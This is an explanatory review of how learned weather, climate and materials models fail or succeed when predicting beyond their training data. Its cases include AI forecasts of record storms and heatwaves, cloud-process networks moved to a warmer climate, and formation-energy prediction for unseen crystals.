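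Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the Full and Rand networks predicted that the storm's pressure would drop below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. The results were similar across all 20 storms. The noTC networks also forecast weakening when the researchers started them from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

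The Rand networks did about as well as the Full ones, so a smaller training set cannot explain the failure. The usual checks would not have revealed it, because the noTC networks matched the others on global weather, weaker tropical storms and the paths of strong ones.

The noTC networks' training data did include pressures below 988 hPa. It contained many deep lows outside the tropics, some with pressures as low as in a Category 5 storm. But those lows draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The tropical cyclones were therefore within the training range when each variable was checked separately, but the combination of values was new.

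The networks trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin did much better. They forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm in that basin, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the noWP networks did about as well as the Full ones. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly indicate location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each basin.

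A strong Atlantic hurricane is therefore a useful example for predicting a Pacific typhoon because the physics is similar, which isn't true of a deep low off Iceland. Similarly, a warm catchment is a good guide to a cool one's future snow but not to its evaporation. A storm can also break every local record and still resemble storms from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, mention a possible case, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which the learned model GraphCast predicted well.

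Building physical balances into the network may not fix the noTC failure. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, forecasts from the Full networks broke gradient-wind balance about as badly as those from the noTC networks, yet the Full networks still predicted the strong storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing training examples were the main problem. They retrained only one model, which needed little enough computation to train 25 times, but they expect other models that learn in the same way to share the weakness.

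### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested existing models on real record-breaking events. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the years on which most of the models had trained. Any later value beyond these counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although a single heatwave can produce thousands of records in neighbouring cells.

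One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. But HRES had the smallest errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in forecasts up to a few days ahead. The pattern was the same in 2018.

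The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they predicted too few records of each kind. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. For cold records, HRES's error hardly changed with the margin, and for heat and wind records it grew only mildly. Zhang and colleagues say the learned models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in their training data.

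These records require less extrapolation than the noTC storms. A record high January temperature in Siberia may be ordinary there in April, and in many places further south in January. The models train on data from the whole globe, so most of the records probably resembled something in their training data.

### Averages, missing examples or a cap

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred makes a model that forecasts extremes too often look good, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also selecting cases in which the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

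Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, raise a different objection. Learned models that issue a single forecast are often trained to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one physically possible course of the weather. Suppose that temperatures of 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C are equally likely and the record is 41 °C. A model that forecasts the average, 39 °C, never forecasts a record, although the chance of one is one in four. A model trained on absolute error is instead trained towards the median, which is also below the record here. A model that picks one of the four outcomes at random forecasts a record a quarter of the time, which is the correct frequency.

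Aiming for a middle value can therefore explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on them. On days that reach 42 °C, the average forecast and the random pick are both 3 °C too low on average, but the random pick has a larger root mean square error, at 3.7 °C. HRES must have had another advantage. One possibility is its finer grid. Another is the reference data, because Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own starting analyses (ECMWF's estimates of the current weather) and the standard learned models against ERA5. HRES also had smaller errors when they scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analyses, but those analyses may favor HRES.

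A shortage of examples is the best-supported explanation for the failures on tropical storms. The noTC and Rand networks had the same design and training method, so any smoothing from squared error should have affected both, but only the noTC networks, which were trained without strong storms, failed badly. Even the Full networks made storms somewhat too weak, which may be due to smoothing, the rarity of such storms in the data, or both. The same causes could explain why the Swiss LSTM failed to reproduce floods from its own training data.

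The evidence for a cap is weaker. A cap would explain errors that grow steadily with the margin by which an event breaks the record, but so would forecasting an average. If the temperature in the example had reached 44 °C, the forecast of 39 °C would have been 5 °C too low instead of 3 °C. No theoretical prediction limit like the LSTM's is known for these models. A better test is whether a learned model that does not forecast an average can predict values beyond the local record.

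### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. GenCast uses diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into a possible future state. WeatherNext 2 perturbs its networks to produce different forecasts, and its training rewards ensembles whose spread matches the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same ERA5 data.

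In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues reported the opposite for heat. They compared both models with the ensemble from ECMWF's numerical model, the IFS, over all land in 2022, using nearly the same definition of a record. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was set and 0 if not.

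| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also realistic. About 97 records occurred for every 100 they implied, compared with 148 for the uncorrected IFS and 72 for the corrected IFS.

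These results show that the two models' heat forecasts are not strictly capped at the local record. They are weaker evidence about extrapolation beyond anything in the global data, and Wessel and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Part of the gain over the IFS reflects a fault in the IFS itself, whose forecasts are often too cool in hot weather. The simple correction reduced the IFS's share of missed records to the learned models' level, but did so by making it forecast records too often.

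The ranking depends on which data count as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both. The table uses the HRES analyses, on which the operational learned models had also trained. When scored against ERA5, the IFS had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked 5,778 weather stations. At the stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later, when it is daytime over most land. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in either learned ensemble, and 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble.

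Forecasting a range of outcomes has not solved the problem of storm intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the kind of model behind WeatherNext 2, on the tropical cyclones of 2025. FGN forecast a storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. But FGN and GenCast both made peak winds too weak, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the HRES analyses on average. ERA5, on which both models were first trained, makes tropical cyclones too weak. Forecasting a range of outcomes cannot remove an error in the training data, and both models seem to have kept some of this bias despite later training on HRES analyses.

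### The position in late 2026

ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside the IFS since February 2025, and an ensemble version since July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength.

*Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) compares the two systems' forecasts of record heat. In two examples, London in late May and western France in late June, short-range AIFS forecasts were warmer than those of the IFS and closer to the observations. Five to eight days ahead, the AIFS ensemble also gave a stronger signal of the heat. The IFS has underestimated heatwave peaks for years, and ECMWF has not found the cause.

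A model that generally forecasts higher temperatures will do well in a heatwave, so its false alarms matter too. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026) found that in mountainous parts of Europe, AIFS correctly forecast slightly more hot extremes than the IFS but gave many more false alarms. For extreme cold, AIFS gave far fewer false alarms than the IFS on flat land, but in valleys it missed the cold air that collects at night. At one station, its winter forecasts were almost 5 °C too warm, compared with less than 2 °C for the IFS.

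Better intensity data seem to improve AI hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a cyclone model trained on global weather and expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which supply the wind speeds that ERA5 gets wrong. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center used the model in 2025, a season with three Category 5 Atlantic hurricanes. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found the model's Atlantic track forecasts slightly better than the official ones up to three days ahead. The official forecasts were still better than the models at predicting when storms would strengthen rapidly.

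According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), as of 6 September 2026 DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its intensity errors were about the same. A blend of several models, corrected for their past biases, was the most accurate on intensity. In August, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut AIFS's intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms, but as of September it applied only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

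As of early December 2026, the best learned ensembles have the advantage for record heat and cyclone tracks. Whether they also have it for cyclone intensity depends on the training data. For record cold and wind, Zhang and colleagues' results for older models are still the most systematic evidence. Their study left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable. The successful hurricane forecasts do not contradict the noTC experiment, because the historical data already contained Category 5 storms.

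### Generating the missing extremes

If the problem is that the training data lacks extreme storms, one solution is to add simulated ones. Giving rare storms more weight in training, a standard remedy for unbalanced data, doesn't help when the data contains no such storms. Sun and colleagues suggest using physical models to simulate storms stronger than those in the data. A fast learned model could identify which simulations are heading towards an extreme, so that researchers can run the slow physical model on those. Zhang and colleagues also recommend adding simulated extremes to the training data. Hettiarachchi, Hall and Minns did much the same for rivers by adding an estimated maximum flood to their training data.

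Another method alters a real storm. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights during training, to adjust the starting weather instead. Hurricane Fiona (2022) had moved north over the Atlantic. With small changes to the conditions before the storm, it turned west in their weather model, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method shows that such a storm is possible in the model, so the result is only as credible as the model.

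StormGen, from October 2026, generates rainfall directly. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on hourly rainfall maps of south-east Texas from 2015 to 2024, as described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. A user normally supplies the first six hours of a storm and a short description, such as how long it should last and how hard it should rain. One network produces a best estimate of the rest of the storm, and a diffusion model adds variations to all the remaining hours at once. Handling the hours together avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts each step from its own earlier output.

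To test extrapolation, the researchers withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the start of each storm and asked it to generate an extreme storm, without revealing the real storm's duration or peak intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both values. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms, as it would have if StormGen's output were capped.

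StormGen generated 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rain. They lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of the real storm. Over two catchments north of central Houston, the median continuation produced 268 mm of rain in the first 24 hours, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The reference data had 168 mm. StormGen can therefore produce rain beyond its training range, but its median was 60% too high. The task also differed from forecasting because StormGen was asked for an extreme storm, while forecasters don't know beforehand that a storm will be extreme.

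StormGen's other results support using it to widen the range of storms that planners consider. Its catalogue of 6,000 storms contained a close match for about 45% of the most severe 2% of reference storms. The standard method, which moves observed storms to new places, matched 3%, and an equally large catalogue of observed storms matched 33%. Evidence that StormGen improves flood planning is much weaker. Tsao and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures for how many unseen flood responses the added storms cover, and they describe the storms behind one set as altered historical rainfall rather than StormGen's output. They also warn that the model's storms tend to be too long and too wet, and need calibration before being used to estimate a 100-year rainfall.

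## Cloud-process networks moved to a warmer climate

A climate model simulates the atmosphere much as a numerical weather model does, but over decades, so it needs a coarser grid. Its cells are typically 50–100 km wide, while a cloud may be only a few hundred metres across. The equations for air movement can't produce individual clouds on such a grid, but the model must still account for clouds because they carry heat and moisture upwards, reflect sunlight and produce rain. Modellers therefore use a parameterisation, which estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes in a cell from the cell's average conditions, such as temperature and humidity. Flaws in parameterisations cause much of the uncertainty about how much the Earth will warm.

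Models with a grid of 4 km or finer can simulate storm clouds directly, but running one over the whole globe for a century takes far too much computing time. Modellers can instead run the detailed model for a short time and record the average conditions in each coarse cell, along with the heating and moistening that the clouds produced. They then train a neural network to predict the heating and moistening from the average conditions, and use it in place of the parameterisation. However, the training data come from one climate, and the purpose of a climate model is to simulate a different one.

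### A network trained on one year of clouds

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a neural network on data from a global model with a small cloud model inside every cell. The simulated planet was all ocean, with fixed surface temperatures. For each cell, the network received 94 numbers, mainly temperature, humidity and wind at 30 heights, and returned 65, mainly heating and moistening at the same heights. It had nine layers of 256 units and used a variant of ReLU as its activation function. They trained it on about 140 million examples from one simulated year.

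They then ran the network inside the global model for several years. Every half hour, its output changed the simulated atmosphere, which supplied its next input, so errors could build up. With the same ocean temperatures as in training, the model stayed stable and closely reproduced the detailed simulation's average climate and heaviest rain while running about ten times faster.

Next, Rasp and colleagues warmed the whole ocean surface in steps of 1 K (1 °C). The network failed in much warmer climates. At +4 K, the band of strong heating over the tropical rain belt blurred, unrealistic heating patterns appeared lower in the atmosphere, and temperature errors were large, especially in the stratosphere.

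The network did much better in a test that warmed the ocean on one side of the tropics to as much as 3 K above its training temperature and cooled it on the other. Average temperatures in the lower atmosphere stayed within 1 K of those in the detailed simulation. Winds even out temperatures high above the tropics, so a warm patch of ocean probably heats the air above it much less than global warming does. If so, most of the network's inputs stayed near their training range.

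A network trained on half a year from the original climate and half a year from the +4 K climate worked well in both climates and at the warming steps in between, which were not in its training data. This remedy requires training data from a simulation, which can be run with a warmer ocean, so it is not available for networks trained on observations.

### A method that can only average

The ReLU variant in that network has no upper limit, so its outputs might simply have grown too large in warm air. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, tested a random forest, whose outputs cannot fall outside the range of the training outputs. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the humidity at some height exceeds a threshold, until it reaches a small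 group of training examples, and then predicts their average. One advantage here is that the forest never predicts negative rain. Another is that it conserves energy, because all its training examples do.

O'Gorman and Dwyer trained forests to imitate a conventional parameterisation of convection (the rising of warm, moist air), so they could check the forests' predictions in any climate. They used an idealised ocean planet in two states, a control climate with an average surface air temperature of 15 °C and one 6.5 K warmer. In the warmer climate, the forest trained on the control climate had no skill at predicting convective heating within about 25° of the equator. When it ran inside the climate model, the changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and much too large, even though its bounded outputs kept each prediction plausible.

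In the opposite direction, a random forest trained only on the warm climate reproduced the control climate well, except near the poles, where convection matters little. This worked because the control planet's tropics resemble somewhat higher latitudes on the warm planet, whereas nothing on the control planet resembles the warm planet's equator. O'Gorman and Dwyer checked this explanation by training a forest only on the parts of the warm planet more than 25° from the equator. It predicted the control climate's tropics well but failed in the warm climate's tropics.

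Substituting space for time in this way led to wrong LSTM predictions for warming rivers. It works here because the parameterisation follows the same rule at every latitude and depends only on the random forest's inputs.

Rasp and colleagues also trained a network only on the +4 K climate and tested it on the original, colder one. It gave realistic results at the equator but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. It may have done worse there than the random forest because it had to predict heating from radiation as well as convection, and radiation still matters at the poles.

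### Inputs that stay in range

Enforcing physical laws does not solve the problem by itself. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, cite an earlier experiment in which a cloud network obeyed conservation laws almost exactly and still made large errors in a warmer climate. They transform the inputs so that values from a warmer climate fall within the range of the training data. This is like giving x² to a network that has to follow a parabola, except that they base the new inputs on the physics of moist air.

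Humidity shows how this works. Specific humidity, q, is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Relative humidity is the amount of vapour as a share of the most that the air can hold:

relative humidity ≈ 1.6 × p × q / e(T)

where p is the air pressure and e(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air, which rises by roughly 7% per degree. Take air at a pressure of 1,000 hPa and a relative humidity of 80%:

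| Temperature (°C) | Specific humidity (g/kg) | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 80% |
| 14 | 8.0 | 80% |
| 18 | 10.3 | 80% |

Warming of 4 K raises the specific humidity by about 30% (1.07⁴ = 1.31), and warming of 8 K raises it by about 70%. If the highest specific humidity in the training data was 7 g/kg, the second and third rows are outside the training range, although all three rows have the same relative humidity.

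Temperature needs a different treatment. Beucler and colleagues replaced the temperature at each height with an estimate of buoyancy, the upward acceleration of a parcel of air lifted there from near the surface:

buoyancy ≈ g × (parcel temperature − surrounding temperature) / surrounding temperature

A parcel at 282 K in surroundings at 280 K has a buoyancy of 0.070 m/s². If both warm by 4 K, its buoyancy is 0.069 m/s². In a real column the two don't warm by exactly the same amount, so buoyancy does shift somewhat. Buoyancy is also closer to what drives convection, because air rises when it is warmer than its surroundings, whatever the temperature of either.

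The last change is to the latent heat flux, the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface. This flux also grows with warming. Dividing it by the amount of extra vapour that the air near the surface could hold gives a number that depends mainly on wind speed and air density.

Beucler and colleagues then tested a jump of 8 K, from an ocean planet 4 K colder than the reference climate to one 4 K warmer. They also tested the models on a cold planet with continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴ for models trained on the cold ocean planet:

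| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, new inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

With its original inputs, the network's error grew almost thirteenfold in the warm climate. It did far worse there than a linear regression, which it had easily beaten in the cold climate. The new inputs cut the error in the warm climate by four fifths. Some of the remaining rise is unavoidable, because even a network trained in the warm climate had an error of 362. The network with the new inputs never trained on warm data, and its error was only about 17% higher than that.

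Here too, networks did worse when moved to a warmer climate than to a colder one. A network trained on the warm planet with the original inputs had an error of 386 on the cold planet, about twice that of a network trained on the cold planet. Moving a network from the cold planet to the warm one multiplied the error by six.

Beucler and colleagues also tried two standard precautions against overfitting, batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With the original inputs, these raised the error in the warm climate to 3,225. Longer training on the cold climate also made the original network worse in the warm one, while the network with the new inputs mostly kept improving in both.

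### Choosing the stable quantity

The method requires a modeller to know which quantities stay stable as the climate warms, and an obvious choice can work at one height and fail at another. One such choice is the difference between the temperature at each height and the temperature near the surface. About 1.5 km up on the ocean planet, the distribution of this difference changed even less between the cold and warm climates than the distribution of buoyancy did. But temperatures near the top of the troposphere, the layer that contains most weather, hardly change when the surface warms, so subtracting the near-surface temperature creates a shift there. Using this difference also made predictions for the middle latitudes significantly worse.

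Buoyancy has a similar weakness. On the ocean planet, its distribution at a pressure of 150 hPa, roughly 14 km up, changed more between the two climates than temperature's did. In the other two atmospheric models that Beucler and colleagues used, buoyancy's distribution changed less than temperature's at that height. The new inputs also made predictions slightly less accurate at high latitudes.

The new inputs are designed for warming and are less reliable when something else changes. The rule for evaporation works less well over land, where the ground can dry out. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on the warm ocean planet and tested them on an equally warm planet with continents, the new inputs reduced the error only from 1,354 to 1,241. For networks trained on a cold planet with continents and tested on a cold ocean planet, the new inputs increased the error from 247 to 312.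 Using dropout and batch normalisation with the new inputs helped in both cases.

Beucler and colleagues tested the networks offline, comparing single predictions with stored simulation data. Unlike Rasp and colleagues, they did not let the networks' errors feed back into the simulated atmosphere. A low offline error is encouraging, but it does not establish that a simulation using the networks would stay stable or produce the right climate.

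The new inputs also help when warm training data are available. Beucler and colleagues trained networks on varying amounts of data from both the cold and the warm climate, and those with the new inputs had lower error than those without them in about 95% of cases.

### Learned models under a warmer ocean

Newer models learn much more of the atmosphere's behaviour, mostly from past weather rather than detailed simulations. In NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, a conventional solver handles the large-scale movement of air, and a network trained on ERA5 supplies what the solver leaves out (*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends*, 2025). ACE, the Ai2 Climate Emulator, has no such solver. Its network predicts the whole state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and outside conditions such as sea surface temperature (*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature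 Patterns*, 2025).

Researchers test such models by adding 2 K or 4 K to the temperature of the entire ocean surface. Nobody has observed how the atmosphere responds to such a change, so they compare the results with those of physics-based models, in which the air over the ocean warms about as much as the water and the air over land warms more.

The broadest comparison so far comes from Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*. It covers eight models from six groups, nearly all trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The table sets their response to the warmer ocean beside their simulation of 2015–2024, a decade warmer than the training period:

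| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (1° version) | Captured well | Close to the physics-based model |
| DLESyM | Captured well | Close to the physics-based model |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured well | General warming, without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle1.3, MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

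It is not credible that land would cool when the ocean warms by 4 K. The same three models had already fallen short on the much smaller warming of the past decade, so a test on real data gave some warning of the problem. But in California, a test on past warm years had not exposed the LSTM's faulty response to warming. Eight models are too few to say how reliably such a test gives warning.

A physical solver seems to help, but it can't be the only factor, because DLESyM also did well and is purely learned. DLESyM may have been helped by how it fills in sea temperature over land, where some of the models need a placeholder value. Its placeholder rose with the ocean temperature, while in several other models it stayed fixed, which might have limited warming over land. But NeuralGCM and ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no placeholder and responded in opposite ways, so Henn and colleagues conclude that other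 features of the models must matter too.

Purely learned models show the same kind of damping in other tests. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) reports that ArchesWeatherGen stayed stable and warmed in proportion to the ocean, but by too little. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026), a 4 K warmer ocean warmed the land by 3.9 K in NeuralGCM, 3.8 K in the physics-based JAX-GCM and only 1.8 K in LUCIE, a learned model.

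NeuralGCM's good marks for surface temperature hide errors elsewhere. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, ran a version of it for 36 simulated years with a warmer ocean and compared it with seven physics-based models:

| Response per degree of ocean warming | Physics-based models, +4 K | NeuralGCM, +2 K | NeuralGCM, +4 K |
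|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 K | 0.97 K | 0.75 K |
| Global rainfall | +3.4% | +4.2% | +4.1% |

NeuralGCM's temperature response is nearly right at +2 K but well short at +4 K, where the model warms by about 3.0 K instead of 4.2 K. One-year runs of the same model gave 0.89 K of warming per degree at +4 K, so the result depends on the set-up as well as the model. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM has no proper land surface to amplify the warming. The error in the winds is more serious. NeuralGCM moved the southern hemisphere's jet stream 0.64° of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, whereas the physics-based models moved it 0.38° towards the pole.

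NeuralGCM also cooled the air around the base of the tropical stratosphere far too much. In the real record, the stratosphere has cooled while the ocean has warmed, but the cooling came mainly from rising carbon dioxide and declining ozone, neither of which NeuralGCM receives as an input. Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate a warm ocean with a cold stratosphere, much as river networks associate warm air with strong sunlight, and then applied that association to an ocean that had warmed without those changes in carbon dioxide and ozone.

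Supplying carbon dioxide as an input gives a network a different shortcut. Carbon dioxide has risen so steadily that the network can infer the date from its level and learn when particular events happened. Henn and colleagues therefore excluded it from their comparison. An earlier version of ACE2 that received carbon dioxide had reproduced the historical warming, but ACE2.1-ERA5, which did not receive it, failed to do so. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) concludes that the earlier models had relied more on the steady rise of carbon dioxide than on sea temperature. Masking some variables and removing global averages together improved ACE's results on climate data outside its training set. Removing the global average, like the new inputs for cloud networks, takes out a part of the data that shifts as the climate warms.

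The two influences are hard to separate using historical data alone, because carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together. A physics-based model can simulate a change in one without the other. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) therefore uses a version of ACE trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model, instead of on ERA5.

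## Predicting the properties of new materials and molecules

Materials scientists and chemists extrapolate on purpose. Someone looking for a stiffer alloy wants a stiffness above any in the data. Unlike hydrologists, they can often check a prediction by calculating the property. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons, gives many properties from the positions of the atoms. DFT is slow, so researchers train networks on stored DFT results and use the networks to screen long lists of candidates.

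A candidate material or molecule can lie outside the training data in its property or in its structure. A material stiffer than any in the data is an extrapolation in property, and a compound containing an element absent from the data is an extrapolation in structure. Either can occur without the other, because the stiffer material may contain only familiar elements and the compound may have ordinary stiffness.

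Neural networks can fail to predict property values beyond the range of their training data, even when the property is simple. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) describes a test in which deep learning models trained on molecules of up to 400 daltons did poorly at predicting the weights of heavier ones. A molecule's weight is just the sum of the weights of its atoms.

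Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, compared both directions on one dataset. It contains 9,024 layered crystals with atoms of another element between the layers, as in many battery electrodes. The task was to predict formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The table gives the typical error, in electronvolts (eV) per atom, of CGCNN, a graph neural network that treats a crystal as a set of linked atoms:

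| Test compounds | Error |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.063 |
| Layered crystals absent from training | 0.120 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.378 |
| New crystals and new energies together | 0.308 |

New crystals doubled the error, while new energies multiplied it by six. CGCNN's predictions for the new energies stayed close to the training range.

### Leaving out an element or a crystal type

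Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, systematically examined extrapolation in structure. They used three databases of DFT results, the largest with about a million entries. In each test they left out all materials that shared some feature, trained models on the rest, and predicted the formation energies of those left out. The feature was an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a class of crystal symmetry, defined at one of three increasingly broad levels. They kept only groups of at least 200 materials, which gave them more than 700 tests.

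Most of the tests were easy. On one database, the graph network ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. (R² has the same formula as the NSE.) Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, exceeded 0.95 for 68%.

How well a model handles an element missing from its training data depends largely on how it describes elements. ALIGNN receives each element as a list of attributes, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. A network trained without chlorine has still trained on fluorine and bromine, the elements directly above and below it in the table, so chlorine lies between familiar cases. A one-hot code instead gives each element its own input, which is 1 if the element is present and 0 otherwise. The input for a left-out element is always 0 in training, so the network learns nothing about it. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves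 OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, found that physical attributes gave significantly better out-of-distribution results than one-hot codes, especially with small training sets.

Leaving out a symmetry class was an even easier test. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of a different class, so removing all the cubic crystals still leaves near-copies of them in the training data.

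To see which tests involved unfamiliar materials, Li and colleagues represented each material by the numbers a trained model computes for it internally or, for the tree-based models, by its input attributes. They compressed these to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and measured how densely the training materials lay around each test material.

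| Materials left out | Share in regions well covered by training data |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more elements in one compound | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Earlier work had presented success on compounds of five or more elements as an emergent ability of large networks. But nearly all these compounds fell within the range of the training data, so the test measured interpolation even though it was labelled out-of-distribution. ALIGNN's error on these compounds was lower than in an ordinary random test.

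The models did badly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, most of which were far from the training data. More data did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues left hydrogen compounds out of the training set and increased it from about 10,000 materials to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold, while the error on other materials kept falling. When they left out fluorine compounds, the boosted trees' error on them fell for about 20 rounds of training and then rose. Longer training had also made a neural network for clouds less accurate in a warmer climate. Li and colleagues attribute the hydrogen result to overfitting to the training materials but do not know the root cause.

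Their boundary between near and far is approximate because it depends on a two-dimensional picture and a density cut-off that they chose. Predictions for some materials in dense regions still had large errors. As in the argument about convex hulls, whether a case counts as extrapolation depends on the space used to measure it.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A more explicit procedure comes from environmental mapping, where researchers measure something at a few sites and predict it everywhere else. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its average error should match its cross-validation error. The 2020 preprint gives these steps:

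1. Subtract each input's training mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model. One measure of importance is how much the error grows when someone shuffles that input's values.
3. For a new case, find the straight-line distance to the nearest training case.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
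5. Calculate the index for every training case too, but measure to the nearest case in a different cross-validation fold (one of the groups held back in turn).
6. Find the value that 95% of the training cases stay below. A new case with a higher index is outside the area of applicability.

Suppose a model has two inputs with importances of 3 and 0.5, and training cases are on average 4 units apart. A new material differs from its nearest neighbour by 1 standard deviation in the important input and 2 in the other. Its distance is √(3² + 1²) = 3.2, and dividing by 4 gives an index of 0.79. A second material differs by 2 standard deviations in the important input and 1 in the other, so its distance is √(6² + 0.5²) = 6.0 and its index is 1.5. With a threshold of 1, only the second material would be outside.

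The fifth step matters when the data come in clusters. If every training site has a nearly identical neighbour, a random split gives very small distances to the nearest site and a very small cross-validation error. Keeping each cluster within one fold makes both values larger and more realistic. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software for the method and states the rule more generally: a place is outside if it is more dissimilar to the training data than the cross-validation cases were.

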